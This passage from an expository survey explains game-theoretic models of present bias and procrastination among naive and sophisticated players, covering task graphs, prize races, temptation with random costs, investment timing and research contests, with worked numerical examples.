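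So A must know both how biased B is and what B believes about himself. If B could react to A's expectations, A would also have to know what B thinks A believes. Flesch and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to bargaining and to bank runs, where each depositor's decision to withdraw depends on what the others will do.

Kwon (2019) points out in *Behavioral Players in a Game* that a player's naivete can't be common knowledge. A naive player who knew that everyone considered her naive would have to believe they were all wrong. Under Sogo's shared forecast, everyone else believes the optimist, so this disagreement doesn't arise.

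Gans and Landry (2016), in *Procrastination in Teams*, ask what happens to these beliefs when a naif discovers her own bias. Alice was certain she would want to do her share of a joint project, but now finds she doesn't. She might conclude that her partner Bob is biased too, or that he already knows about her bias. She can't use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, to decide, because it does not apply after an event she thought impossible. Gans and Landry let players differ in how far they revise their beliefs about themselves and about their partners. In their model, two naifs share the work efficiently only if one revises mainly her beliefs about herself and the other mainly his beliefs about his partner. They criticise earlier models for assuming that everyone's bias becomes common knowledge the moment it appears.

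### When a rival's weakness is a threat

Sogo's players delay because they expect too much of a colleague, but in other games players do harm by expecting a rival to lack self-control. Haan and Hauck study two people who draw on a shared resource for two periods and split whatever is left in the third. Here, present bias makes a rival take more rather than wait. In an example with β = 1/2, each player takes the following share of the original resource in the first period.

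| Players | Share each takes in period 1 |
|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 30 percent |
| Naive about both players | 40 percent |
| Sophisticated about both players | 41 percent |
| Naive about themselves, sophisticated about the rival | 48 percent |

In the last case, less than 5 percent of the resource is left after the first period. Each player expects to hold back later while the other takes most of what remains, so each takes as much as possible now. These players are the worst off of the three present-biased pairs. The players who are naive about everyone do slightly better than the sophisticates because they are less afraid of each other.

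The same pair of beliefs can stop two people from ever agreeing on how to divide a sum. When one makes an offer, she expects the other to be impatient in later rounds, so she offers little. He expects to be patient then, so he holds out for more. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, she offers about 15 percent of the sum under Haan and Hauck's formula, but he would accept no less than 54 percent. He refuses and makes an equally low offer, which she refuses. If the two had the same beliefs about each other, even wrong ones, they would agree immediately. Haan and Hauck acknowledge that the breakdown would be less extreme if players learned from the refusals.

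### What people expect of themselves and others

Evidence suggests that people judge others more realistically than themselves. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, surveyed 57 accounting students who each had to choose a company to analyse and email the choice to their instructor. No two students could analyse the same company, and the instructor approved choices in order of arrival, so the students were in a mild race. On average, they predicted that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days, and about a quarter missed the deadline.

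Students in the survey may have delayed because they were busier than they expected, rather than because of present bias. Fedyk therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose how many rounds of a tedious task to do, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later date. They chose about 3.3 fewer rounds when the work was immediate. They expected other participants to cut back by about 1.4 rounds and their own choices to change almost not at all. The published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* estimates a true β of 0.82. Participants believed that other people's β was 0.87 and that their own was 1.03, which means no present bias.

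These estimates weaken Sogo's case in two ways. First, people seem to discount a colleague's optimism. If the nine overestimated the optimist's β by 0.05, as the participants did with each other, they would expect 0.75 instead of 0.9 and would act at once. Second, the nine are unusual by this evidence, because they need a fairly accurate view of their own bias, or they would delay even without a race. Someone with a β of 0.82 who expects no bias tomorrow would, working alone, put off any task with a cost above 2.82 until period 3. If such people agreed to wait in a race, they would act just as late as they would alone. However, averages can hide individual differences, and Sogo needs only one colleague whose promises the others believe.

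## Races that take several steps

In every race so far, a player finishes with a single act. A thesis, a product launch or a lawsuit takes many steps, and the player can change route or give up partway. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents such a task as a network called a task graph. Each point is a state of progress, and each arrow is a step from one state to another at some cost. No sequence of steps leads back to an earlier state.

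The player is a naif, and δ is 1. At each point, the naif adds up the costs of every route to the finish, but multiplies the cost of the next step by a factor b above 1. The naif takes one step along the route with the lowest total, then recalculates from the new position. The factor b corresponds to 1/β, because multiplying the next step's cost by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, leads to the same choices as multiplying all later costs by 0.7.

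Kleinberg and Oren give an example with b = 2 and three routes, two of which share their first step.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | How it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 36 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 32 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 34 |

The naif starts on route B. After the step that B and C share, the naif perceives the rest of B as 2 × 8 + 8 = 24 and the rest of C as 2 × 2 + 16 = 20, and so switches to C. The actual total is then 26, the highest of the three routes. With b = 1.43, the naif would take route A.

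### Starting without finishing

If there is a reward at the finish and the player is free to quit, a naif can complete the early steps and then give up. Suppose the reward is 10, b = 1.43 and the two steps cost 1 and 8. At the start, the naif perceives a total cost of 1.43 + 8 = 9.43, which is less than the reward, and begins. After the first step, the remaining cost seems to be about 11.4, so the naif quits, having incurred a cost of 1 without getting the reward.

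A deadline partway through can prevent this. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with b = 2 taking a three-week course with two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and passing is worth 16. In week 1 she does no project and plans to do one in each remaining week. In week 2, doing one project now and one later seems to take 8 + 4 = 12 units, and leaving both until week 3 seems to take 2 + 9 = 11, so she leaves both. In week 3 the two projects seem to take 18, which is more than passing is worth, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, she passes.

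Removing options can also backfire. In the journal version of *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren imagine someone who takes up the violin believing they will work hard enough to become a concert violinist. They never do, but they enjoy playing at a lower level, and they would not have started without the false hope. Researchers still use the model to ask which steps a teacher or a platform should add or remove. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), for instance, studies how to steer the player through a chosen set of important tasks.

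### How repeated delay multiplies the cost

The most damaging task graph is a fan, which Kleinberg and Oren adapt from Akerlof's story of an unsent box. Each day the player can finish or wait. Waiting takes no effort, but finishing after i delays takes gⁱ units of effort, where g is above 1. After n delays the player must finish.

As Sarver found for rising costs, the naif puts the task off every day if g is below b. With b = 1.43, g = 1.2 and n = 10, a task that cost 1 on the first day ends up costing the naif 1.2¹⁰ = 6.19. After fifty delays, it would cost about 9,100.

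No task graph can lead to a much worse outcome than this. If the minimum remaining cost is d, a naif won't take a step that raises it above b × d, because that step would look worse than staying on the minimum-cost route. Each step can therefore multiply the minimum remaining cost by at most b. Over ten delays the limit is 1.43¹⁰, or about 35 times the original minimum cost, and a fan comes close to it when g is just below b.

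Kleinberg and Oren also prove that any graph in which a naif expends an exponentially large multiple of the minimum effort must contain a large fan, though it may only appear after merging neighbouring points. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) contains a sharper version: if the naif expends more than b^(k−2) times the minimum effort, the graph contains a fan with at least k chances to finish. With b = 1.43, a naif who expends six times the minimum must have had at least seven chances. The practical advice is to design large tasks so that people don't repeatedly get the same chance to put them off.

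On the fan, b is the same every day. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, let the player draw a new b each day. If a player on our fan has no bias on one day in three, the expected cost falls from 6.19 to about 1.60, because the player usually finishes on an early unbiased day. These unbiased days keep the expected cost low only if the cost of finishing grows slowly enough. If it doubles every day and the player waits on two days in three, the expected cost still grows exponentially with the number of days. For tasks in which a delay never leaves the player worse placed than at the start, Gravin and colleagues find that the expected cost rises at most in proportion to the number of days.

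### Two naifs on the fan

Saraf and colleagues turn the task graph into a race. Two naifs with the same b start together, and each step takes one period. The first to finish wins a prize r, and if they tie, each gets r/2. The loser must still do all the work of completing the task, whereas the loser in Brocas and Carrillo's race could stop.

On the fan, both players finishing at once is an equilibrium if the prize is large enough. If the rival finishes today, a player who also finishes today sees a cost of b and receives r/2. A player who waits plans to finish tomorrow at a cost of g, with no prize. Finishing today is at least as good if

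b − r/2 ≤ g, or equivalently r ≥ 2(b − g).

Both players delaying to the end can also be an equilibrium. If the rival will not finish until after n delays, a player who finishes any earlier wins the whole prize. On most days the player therefore expects to win r by finishing today or by finishing tomorrow, so the prize has no effect on the choice and the player waits. Only after n − 1 delays does it matter. Finishing then looks like b·gⁿ⁻¹ − r, and waiting one more day, for a tie, looks like gⁿ − r/2. The player waits if

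r ≤ 2(b − g)·gⁿ⁻¹.

No date in between can be an equilibrium. For both players to finish after i delays, the prize r must be small enough that neither prefers to win by finishing a day earlier, which requires r ≤ 2(b − g)·gⁱ⁻¹. It must also be large enough that neither prefers to give up the tie and wait another day, which requires r ≥ 2(b − g)·gⁱ. Since g is above 1, no prize meets both conditions.

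With b = 1/0.7, g = 1.2 and n = 10, the two limits are 0.46 and 2.36.

| Prize | What can happen in equilibrium | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.46 | Both delay to the end | 6.19 |
| Between 0.46 and 2.36 | Both finish at once, or both delay to the end | 1 or 6.19 |
| Above 2.36 | Both finish at once | 1 |

A prize of 0.46 can therefore save the two players more than 10 in total. By comparison, a lone naif who was free to quit would need a reward of about 8.8 to finish on the last day. Saraf and colleagues suggest that an instructor who wants projects early without moving the deadline could offer a little extra credit for the first submission.

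The small prize prevents delay only if each player expects the other to finish at once, which the model does not guarantee. The prize needed to rule out joint delay grows exponentially with the length of the fan. With fifty delays instead of ten, a prize of 0.46 is still enough to make finishing at once an equilibrium, but delaying to the end together is also an equilibrium for any prize up to about 3,500. If tied players each received the full prize, as in Brocas and Carrillo's race, no prize would rule out joint delay.

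### Longer tasks with one best route

In the fan, finishing at once is both the cheapest route and the single quickest one. Saraf and colleagues prove that for any task graph with such a route, both players can follow it in equilibrium if the prize is at least 2b times the cost of the route's most expensive step.

The proof goes step by step. If the rival follows the best route, a player who takes any detour loses the race and gives up r/2. The detour appears to save at most b times the cost of the step it avoids, because the best route is the cheapest and the detour can't reduce the true total. So if r/2 is at least this large, the player stays on the route at every step.

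This bound is larger than necessary. The detour's true total cost is at least as high as the best route's, so it can appear lower only because of the extra weight b − 1 on today's cost. A prize of 2(b − 1) times the highest step cost is therefore enough, and no prize is needed when there is no bias. On our fan, the published bound is 2.86, this tighter bound is 0.86, and the exact requirement is 0.46.

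An organiser could instead pay players directly for taking the right steps. On the fan this costs the same as a race, because a bonus of 0.23 to each player for finishing on the first day also adds up to 0.46. On a longer task the race can be much cheaper. Saraf and colleagues describe a chain of steps with a tempting detour at each one. With our numbers, each of ten steps might take 1 unit of effort today, or 1.2 tomorrow if the player takes the day off. Direct bonuses would need to be 0.23 per step for each player, or 4.57 in all. A single prize of 0.46 has the same effect, because a player who delays at any step risks losing it.

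The weakness of this saving is that a player who takes one day off can no longer win the prize against a rival who never slips. The race then gives the player no reason to resist the remaining detours, while step-by-step bonuses would still work. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) explores dividing the task into smaller pieces, a remedy that needs no rival. If a naif on the fan could split the first day's effort of 1 into three equal daily parts, starting today would seem to take 1.43/3 + 2/3 = 1.14. This is less than the 1.2 for finishing tomorrow, so the naif would start.

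### When a bigger prize makes a player slower

Saraf and colleagues show that a larger prize can slow players down, even though it ought to make them hurry. In their example, both players have b = 10 and the rival takes the direct route.

| Route | Steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 100 |
| Slow road | 4 | 11 |

The shortcut and the slow road share their first step, which leads to a junction. The shortcut's whole cost of 100 comes in the step after the junction.

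With a prize of 1, the player takes the direct route and ties, at a net cost of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The shortcut costs far more than the prize, and a player who takes the slow road incurs a higher cost than on the direct route and loses the race.

With a prize of 300, the direct route offers a net gain of 150 − 2 = 148. The shortcut wins the whole prize and seems to offer 300 − 100 = 200, so the player heads for the junction. There the cost of 100 becomes immediate and looks like 1,000, far more than the prize. The slow road seems to cost at most 20, so the player takes it, incurs a cost of 11 and loses a race that a player offered a prize of only 1 would have tied. In this example, the player gives up the direct route for any prize above 196, but would take the shortcut only for a prize of nearly 1,000.

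A value of 10 for b is extreme, since it corresponds to β = 0.1. The same reversal can happen with β = 0.7, but only for a narrow range of shortcut costs. Suppose the direct route costs 2 and the slow road 2.2, with the costs falling on later steps as before. Raising the prize from 1 to 2 then makes the player slower only if the shortcut costs between 2.94 and 3. With a large prize r, the shortcut must cost less than about r/2 to attract the player at the start, and more than about r/b to deter them at the junction. Both conditions can hold only if b is above 2, so β must be below one half. Large prizes on a graph of this shape therefore don't cause the reversal for players with a moderate bias.

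Saraf and colleagues also construct a case in which a smaller prize makes a player faster. The rival again takes the direct route, which costs 8, and b is 10. With a prize of 10, the player does the same. With a prize of 2, the player gives up on the race and prefers a slow route that costs 5. But the player faces that cost right after setting out, when it seems like 50, and so switches to a quicker route with costs of 2 and 15, for a total of 17.

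### Finding the smallest prize that works

These reversals rule out setting the prize by raising it from zero until the player stays on the desired route. A prize just large enough at one step may be too large at another, and a player who leaves for a quicker route at a low prize may come back at a higher one.

Saraf and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that finds every prize for which a chosen route is an equilibrium. It assumes that the rival follows the route, and compares each step along it with every other step the player could take from the same point. After any step, the player plans to do one of three things:

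- finish as cheaply as possible and ignore the race;
- finish as cheaply as possible among the routes that at least tie, for r/2;
- finish as cheaply as possible among the routes that win, for r.

Which plan looks best depends on the prize r, and changes at no more than two values of r. Comparing two steps therefore divides the possible prizes into at most five ranges. Within each range, a linear inequality determines which prizes keep the player on the route. The algorithm keeps only the prizes that pass every comparison at every point, then returns the smallest or reports that none exists. On our fan, it would return 0.46 for finishing at once and zero for delaying to the end, and report that no prize works for any date in between.

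The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, so the calculation is practical for large tasks. By contrast, *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* shows that finding which steps to delete so that a lone naif reaches the goal is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The two problems differ in that Saraf and colleagues' players cannot quit, and Saraf and colleagues leave open whether their problem would stay easy if players could. Their algorithm also does not guarantee that players will choose the desired equilibrium when another exists.

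### Unknown biases and more rivals

If the players have different biases and everyone knows them, the prize only has to be large enough for the more biased player. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) studies a more lopsided research contest, in which a present-biased leader needs one more breakthrough and a time-consistent chaser needs two.

It is harder to set a prize when nobody knows the rival's bias. Saraf and colleagues let each player draw b from a known distribution and see only their own draw. On the fan, they find an equilibrium in which each player finishes at once if

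b ≤ g + rp/2,

and otherwise delays to the end. Here p is the chance that the rival finishes at once. Since both players follow the same rule, p must also equal the chance that a random draw of b is below this limit.

A small prize can now fail completely. Suppose b is 1.2 plus an exponentially distributed random amount (large values are rare) that averages 0.23, so the average b is still 1.43. With a prize of 0.45, the only solution is p = 0. Each player doubts that the rival will finish today, so waiting seems less risky, which makes both less likely to finish. A prize of 1 raises p to 84 percent, with an average cost to each player of about 1.8. A prize of 2 raises p to 99 percent and lowers the average cost to about 1.07.

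Getting most players to finish without delay is easier than keeping the average cost low, because the few who delay on a long fan incur enormous costs. If biases follow the exponential distribution, the prize must grow in proportion to n to keep the average cost from rising. If very strong biases are more common than that, the prize must grow exponentially in n.

When b is known, adding rivals raises the total prize needed. If m players share the prize in a tie, each gets r/m, so the prize on the fan must be at least m(b − g). A class of ten students would need 2.29 in total, still 0.23 each. When biases are unknown, a large group might help because someone in it probably has very little bias. Saraf and colleagues test this with a distribution that has many strong biases, and conclude that the number of rivals matters little. Their formulas support this for large prizes but less so for small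 ones. Going from two players to an unlimited number raises the chance that a given player finishes at once from 90 to 92 percent at a prize of 10 per player, and from 50 to 73 percent at a prize of 2 per player.

All these results for unknown biases concern the fan graph. On other graphs, players with intermediate biases may choose intermediate routes, and Saraf and colleagues give an example in which no equilibrium uses only two routes.

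### Why rivalry helps these naifs and hurts Sogo's

In Sogo's three-period race, players finish later because they expect an optimistic colleague to act tomorrow, and the colleague doesn't. Saraf et al. exclude this mistake by using an equilibrium in which each naif predicts the rival's whole path correctly and is wrong only about their own later choices. A naif who knows that the rival will finish today can see that waiting means losing, however confident they are about tomorrow. Sarafidis's "equilibrium", which removed the delay in Sogo's race, rests on the same assumption.

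The assumption that naifs foresee a rival's present bias but not their own is a strong one. When both players delay to the end, each knows that the rival will put the task off for ten days, yet each day expects to finish it the next day and win. Fedyk's participants only partly fit this assumption, because they underestimated other people's bias as well as their own.

Whether players delay also depends on the rule for ties. Paying only one winner would prevent the delay in Sogo's race, and splitting the prize prevents delay on the fan. Even a naif who wrongly expects the rival to wait today and finish tomorrow can win r instead of r/2 by finishing today, so the naif finishes today if the prize r is at least 0.46.

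The two models also start with different players. Sogo's nine employees are nearly sophisticated and would have finished in the first period alone, so a race could only slow them down. A complete naif on the fan delays to the end even without a race, so a race can't delay them further. But a race can hurt a naif here too if they do well alone. In the example with the prize of 300, the player predicts the rival's route perfectly but still ends up on the slow road, because they mispredict their own choice at the junction.

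### Spending effort early or late in a lawsuit

Naifs can also act sooner because they misjudge a rival. Friehe and Pham (2024), in *The influence of present-biased plaintiffs' sophistication on endogenous timing and effort*, model a trial between a present-biased plaintiff and a defendant who has no present bias but knows about hers. The plaintiff can prepare her case early, so that the defendant sees her effort before choosing his own, or she can wait, so that both choose at the same time. The cost of effort is immediate, and the winner's judgment J comes later. There is no ordinary discounting.

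If the plaintiff exerts effort e and the defendant exerts effort f, the plaintiff wins with probability γe / (γe + f), where γ measures the merit of her case. At γ = 1, equal effort gives equal chances, and a lower γ favours the defendant. A time-consistent plaintiff prefers to act early unless γ = 1, in which case timing makes no difference to her.

The next table takes a weak case with γ = 0.2, β = 0.7 and a judgment of 100.

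| | Naive plaintiff | Sophisticated plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Own effort she expects if she waits | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| Defendant's effort she expects if she waits | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Value of waiting, as she sees it now | 1.94 | 3.32 |
| Value of acting early | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| What she does | Acts early | Waits |

The naive plaintiff believes that she will fight hard later and that the defendant, expecting this, will fight equally hard. She acts early to avoid an expensive battle that would never have happened. The sophisticated plaintiff knows that she will make less effort later and that the defendant will respond by making less effort too, so waiting looks better to her.

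The naif therefore acts at the same time as a time-consistent plaintiff, but for a mistaken reason, and this timing doesn't help her. Present bias also makes her spend too little when she acts early. In the long-run view, her case is worth 4.55, slightly less than the 4.74 the sophisticate gets by waiting.

With β = 0.7, a sophisticate waits whatever the merit of her case, and a naif acts early only if γ is below about 0.29. In strong cases, the sophisticate can instead act early while the naif waits, but only if the bias is weaker and the parameters fall within a narrow range. At γ = 1.5, β must be between about 0.954 and 0.960.

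Before the trial, the defendant can offer a settlement. A naive plaintiff expects to have no present bias during the trial, so she demands more than a sophisticated one would. Friehe and Pham predict that if the defendant can't tell which type he faces, naive plaintiffs will end up in court more often. At β = 0.7 the effect looks small. In an evenly balanced case with a judgment of 100, a naive plaintiff accepts any offer of at least 17.5 and a sophisticated one any offer of at least 17.0, while a trial would cost the defendant about 65. He would risk the lower offer only if he thought the chance that the plaintiff was naive was about 1 percent or less.

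## Races in which costs, payoffs or progress are random

If the cost of a task varies unpredictably from day to day, even a time-consistent player may wait for a day when it is lower. Waiting helps only if the player acts when that day comes, and a present-biased player must rely on a later self to do so.

### A temptation whose price changes

In their second model, Brocas and Carrillo study a tempting activity, such as buying something on credit. The player enjoys the reward v immediately and pays the cost c one period later. Each period brings a new random cost, which the player sees before deciding. The player is a sophisticate and has no deadline.

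Acting is worth v − βδc to today's self, who therefore breaks even at a cost of v/(βδ), or 15.87 when β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and v = 10. From the long-run view, the purchase is a loss at any cost above v/δ, or 11.11. Brocas and Carrillo reserve the word "rush" in this model for buying at a cost above 15.87, when even today's self expects to lose.

To see why anyone would do that, suppose later selves buy whenever the cost is at most k. Let F be the chance of such a cost in any period, and A the average cost when they buy. Adding up the chances that they buy in one period, in two periods and so on, today's self values waiting at βδW, where

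W = F(v − δA) / [1 − δ(1 − F)].

W is the long-run value of leaving the decision to later selves. Today's self buys if v − βδc is at least βδW, or equivalently if

c ≤ v/(βδ) − W.

If every self uses the same cutoff in equilibrium, k must equal the right-hand side. W is positive when a player expects later selves to act only if the cost is low enough to be worthwhile, so the player waits for a cost below the break-even level. If the player expects them to act when the cost is too high, W is negative and the player will accept a cost above that level.

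Both expectations can be correct for the same person. Brocas and Carrillo draw the cost from a bell curve, but two possible costs are enough to show this. Suppose the cost is 8 with probability 1/4 and 17 with probability 3/4.

| What later selves do | W | Today's cutoff | What today's self does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only at 8 | 2.15 | 13.72 | Buys only at 8 |
| Buy at either cost | −3.28 | 19.15 | Buys at either cost |

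A hasty self that sees a cost of 17 loses 0.71 by buying and would rather never buy. But it expects the next self to buy at any price, which it values at −2.06, so buying now is the smaller loss. Every self would prefer the patient equilibrium, which is worth 2.26 to today's self before it sees the cost, compared with 0.71 for the hasty equilibrium. Brocas and Carrillo conclude that whether people resist temptation depends on how much they trust their own future decisions.

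With the bell curve, there are at most two stable equilibria. Depending on the parameter values, the player may rush in both, in one or in neither. A time-consistent player has only one equilibrium and never rushes in it.

A naif avoids the hasty equilibrium in our example, because the naif expects later selves to refuse a cost of 17, as time-consistent players would, and so refuses it too. A final date also leaves only one equilibrium. If the player is free never to buy, the last self refuses a cost of 17, so the self before it can safely wait. The same reasoning applies back to the first period, which leaves only the patient equilibrium. If the player must buy by the final date, the last self buys at any cost, and only the hasty equilibrium remains.

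### Letting the rival rush

Now suppose two such players want something that only one of them can have, such as the last car at a dealer's. If the rival buys with probability p in each period, today's self can leave the decision to later selves only if the rival also waits. The cutoff is still v/(βδ) − W, but W becomes

W = (1 − p)F(v − δA) / [1 − δ(1 − p)(1 − F)].

In the formula, a player who acts gets the full payoff even if the rival acts in the same period. The rival brings W closer to zero, whether W was positive or negative, so both cutoffs move toward 15.87 from opposite sides.

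The patient player becomes less willing to wait, because the rival may take the item before the price is low. If both players buy only at a cost of 8, the cutoff rises from 13.72 to 14.81. Each player would still refuse a cost of 17 but would now accept 14.5, which they would refuse if alone. The long-run value to each player falls from 2.15 to 1.42.

A rival makes the hasty player less hasty. This player was buying at a loss only to stop a later self from doing something worse, and a rival who buys first prevents that without the player taking the loss. If the rival is sure to buy today, waiting gives the player a payoff of zero, which is better than losing 0.71. Brocas and Carrillo describe the player as trying to "let the rival rush".

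In our example, it is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both players to buy at any cost. They can both be patient, or one can rush while the other buys only at a cost of 8. In the second case, the rushing player still has a long-run value of −3.28, and the other gets 0.70. When costs follow a bell curve, the effect is smaller. The hasty cutoff falls but can stay above the break-even cost.

So whether rivalry helps depends on how the players would behave alone. Brocas and Carrillo find a similar benefit when one person must make two tempting purchases, one after the other. A person who expects to rush into the second is less eager to make the first, because delaying the first also delays the second.

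### When to invest

The cost of an investment usually comes before the payoff. Economists often treat the opportunity to invest as an option, which a firm uses up when it invests. The firm then loses the chance to see whether the project becomes more valuable before committing, so it should wait until the project is worth much more than it costs.

*Investment under uncertainty and time-inconsistent preferences* (Grenadier and Wang, 2007) adds present bias to this theory. The value of the project changes continuously, so the model can't divide time into today's period and all later ones. It instead uses a version of present bias that Christopher Harris and David Laibson developed for continuous time. As *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Yan, Wang and Zhu, 2024) describes it, the "present" lasts for a random length of time and is equally likely to end at any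 instant. The next self then takes over, and the current self multiplies all payoffs after that moment by β.

Suppose a project costs 10, and its value has no trend but fluctuates by about 32 percent a year. The entrepreneur has β = 0.7 and a long-run discount factor of 0.9 per year, and the present lasts two years on average. The table gives the value at which each type of entrepreneur would invest, both for a project that pays off all at once and for one that pays a stream of earnings. For the stream, the value is the total value of the earnings, discounted at the long-run rate.

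| Entrepreneur | Payoff all at once | Payoff spread over time |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Naive | 16.6 | 33.5 |
| Sophisticated | 16.3 | 30.2 |

If the payoff comes all at once, as when a founder sells a company, both present-biased entrepreneurs invest too soon, because the gain from investing is immediate while the larger gain from waiting may go to a later self. If the payoff is spread over time, both invest too late, because the cost is immediate but most of the earnings come later. The current self values a project with a long-run value of 20 at only about 15.

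The sophisticate invests before the naif whether the payoff is immediate or comes as a stream of earnings. The naif expects later selves to invest at the right moment. The sophisticate knows that they will invest when the project's value is still too low if the payoff is immediate, and wait until it is too high if the payoff is a stream of earnings. Both mistakes make waiting less valuable. Foresight therefore leaves the sophisticate worse off than the naif with an immediate payoff and better off with a stream of earnings. If the project starts out worth less than any of these thresholds, the sophisticate loses 5 percent of the opportunity's long-run value with an immediate payoff, and the naif loses 4 percent. With a stream of earnings, the sophisticate loses 11 percent and the naif 16 percent.

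An average present of two years is long. If the average is only a month, a naif invests in the project with an immediate payoff when its value reaches 13.8, and a sophisticate when it reaches 12.0. As the present shrinks toward an instant, the naif's threshold falls to 12.9 and the sophisticate's falls to 10, which is the project's cost. The sophisticate's threshold falls this far because each self invests just before the next one would, until waiting has no value.

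When the investment yields a stream of earnings and the present lasts only one year, no single threshold is an equilibrium for the sophisticate. At the only candidate threshold, the current self would rather leave the investment to its successor. The same difficulty led Brocas and Carrillo to a solution with random behavior in the task with a fixed cost.

Grenadier and Wang also consider an industry of present-biased entrepreneurs, each playing against competitors and their own future selves. Yan and colleagues apply the same discounting to companies that decide when to pay dividends, and find that present-biased managers start paying sooner, which lowers the value of the firm. This fits the case in which the payoff comes all at once, because a dividend is an immediate reward.

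### A leader who can afford to rest

The players' rate of progress can also be random. In Chen and Liu's research contest, the present-biased leader needs one more breakthrough to win a prize v before a fixed deadline, and the time-consistent chaser needs two. Chen and Liu give the example of a doctoral student who has made some progress and is now taking it easy, and a supervisor who hires a research assistant to compete with the student.

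Each player decides at every instant whether to work, which costs c per unit of time. A player's breakthroughs arrive at random, and only while that player works. There is no ordinary discounting. The leader is a sophisticate whose present lasts only an instant. Each player sees their own breakthroughs. The organiser commits in advance either to announce the chaser's first breakthrough immediately or to reveal nothing until the contest ends.

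Suppose a year of work produces one breakthrough on average. The leader works at a given moment if

β(v − U) ≥ c,

where U is the long-run value of the contest to him if he doesn't succeed at that moment. With plenty of time left, U is high, because he can always win later, so he rests. As the deadline approaches, U falls and he starts work.

With β = 0.7, v = 10 and c = 3, the leader works once U is 5.71 or less. If there were no chaser and he worked for the last s years, U would be 7(1 − e^(−s)), which is below 5.71 when s is less than 1.69. He would therefore rest for the first 1.3 years of a three-year contest.

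He works from the first day when there is a chaser in the contest. The chance that she catches up keeps U below 5.25 before her first breakthrough and below 3.5 after it. Both bounds are below 5.71, so he works whether or not the organiser announces her progress.

The chaser also starts immediately. If she gets her first breakthrough, she works until the contest ends. If she still has none with about 0.97 years left, she gives up, because a breakthrough would then leave her too little time to get another. At that point, the chance to compete for the prize on equal terms would be worth 3 to her, the same as the cost of a year of work.

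This remedy fails if the chaser's chances of winning are too low. When c = 4, a first breakthrough would be worth at most 3 to her, so she never tries. The leader then behaves as if he were alone and rests for the first 1.75 years. A supervisor therefore won't speed up the student by hiring an assistant who has no realistic hope of winning.

### Whether to announce the chaser's progress

Announcements start to matter when the leader's bias is strong enough for him to rest even with a chaser in the contest. According to Chen and Liu, if the organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader's start depends on two dates. He starts on the earlier date if she has made the breakthrough by then, as soon as she makes it if that happens between the two dates, and otherwise on the later date. He waits longer when there is no announcement because this means she is still two steps from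 winning. If her progress is hidden, he can't tell how close she is and starts at some time between the two dates.

Hiding the chaser's progress never makes her give up sooner, and sometimes she keeps going longer. A hidden first breakthrough doesn't alert the leader, so she has a better chance of making the second while he is still resting. In Chen and Liu's numerical calculations, announcing breakthroughs makes the leader start sooner on average if the deadline is far enough away. With a short deadline and a mild bias, secrecy can make him start sooner instead.

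The exact starting dates in these cases may be wrong. Just before the leader is due to start, the chaser may be working while the leader rests, so the leader risks falling behind or losing. This risk makes U lower than it will be on the starting date, and by Chen and Liu's condition a low U means that the leader should already be working. But if he worked steadily at that point, U would rise and he would prefer to rest. The condition therefore seems to imply a period of partial effort instead of a direct switch from rest to work. The example with c = 3 avoids this problem because the leader never wants to rest.

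Chen and Liu acknowledge that a late start does not prove present bias. A time-consistent leader may also start late if resuming work has a fixed cost, or if the organiser pays the prize only at the deadline and the leader discounts it in the ordinary way. But a late start requires a deadline, because without one the players face the same problem at every moment and the leader has no reason to rest now and start later.

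The late start also depends on an extreme form of present bias, in which the future begins an instant from now. When the present instead lasts for a random time, as in Grenadier and Wang's model, Chen and Liu find that a single player either works from the beginning or never works.

### Combining two kinds of equilibrium

Each model so far covers a particular game, but Huang and Zhou (2021) look for a general method in *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game*. In a Dynkin game, two players watch a randomly changing state, such as a price, and the game ends when either player chooses to stop. A player's plan is the set of states in which they will stop.

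Huang and Zhou allow any discounting in which people are at least as patient about distant delays as about immediate ones. More exactly, the weight on an event s + t periods away must be at least the product of the weights on events s and t periods away. The β-δ formula meets this condition, since βδˢ × βδᵗ is less than βδˢ⁺ᵗ whenever β is below 1.

They first hold the rival's plan fixed and look for an equilibrium within one player, which is a plan that none of that player's selves wants to abandon. They then look for a pair of plans in which each is such an equilibrium against the other, and call this pair a "soft" equilibrium.

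A player may have several plans that no self would abandon, and some may be worse than others. Huang and Zhou therefore define a "sharp" equilibrium, in which each player uses the plan that is best for all of that player's selves in every state. In the tempting purchase, buying at either cost is a plan that no self will abandon alone, but buying only at 8 is at least as good for every self when the cost is 8 and better when it is 17. The hasty plan therefore meets the soft test but not the sharp one. The same is true in the race where one player rushes and the other lets them. The sharp test assumes that a player's selves can settle on their best plan, but Brocas and Carrillo's hasty player does not trust their other selves to do so.

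To find an equilibrium, Huang and Zhou have one player find the best plan against the rival's current plan, then have the rival do the same, and repeat until neither plan changes. The procedure works under two main conditions. First, a player must do no worse when the rival stops first than when both stop together, and no worse when both stop together than when the player stops first. Second, the reward for outlasting the rival must not be expected to grow faster than the player discounts it. If it does, the procedure can cycle through the same plans without end. Huang and Zhou construct a game with only three states that has no equilibrium, not even a soft one.

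Huang and Zhou assume that a player benefits from waiting for the rival to act, which makes their game a war of attrition, the opposite of a race. Their existence results don't apply to the race for a costly task, because a player who finishes second gets nothing. Huang and Zhou expect that without this assumption players would have to randomise, as Brocas and Carrillo's procrastinators do in the slow race.

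### Which firm gives in

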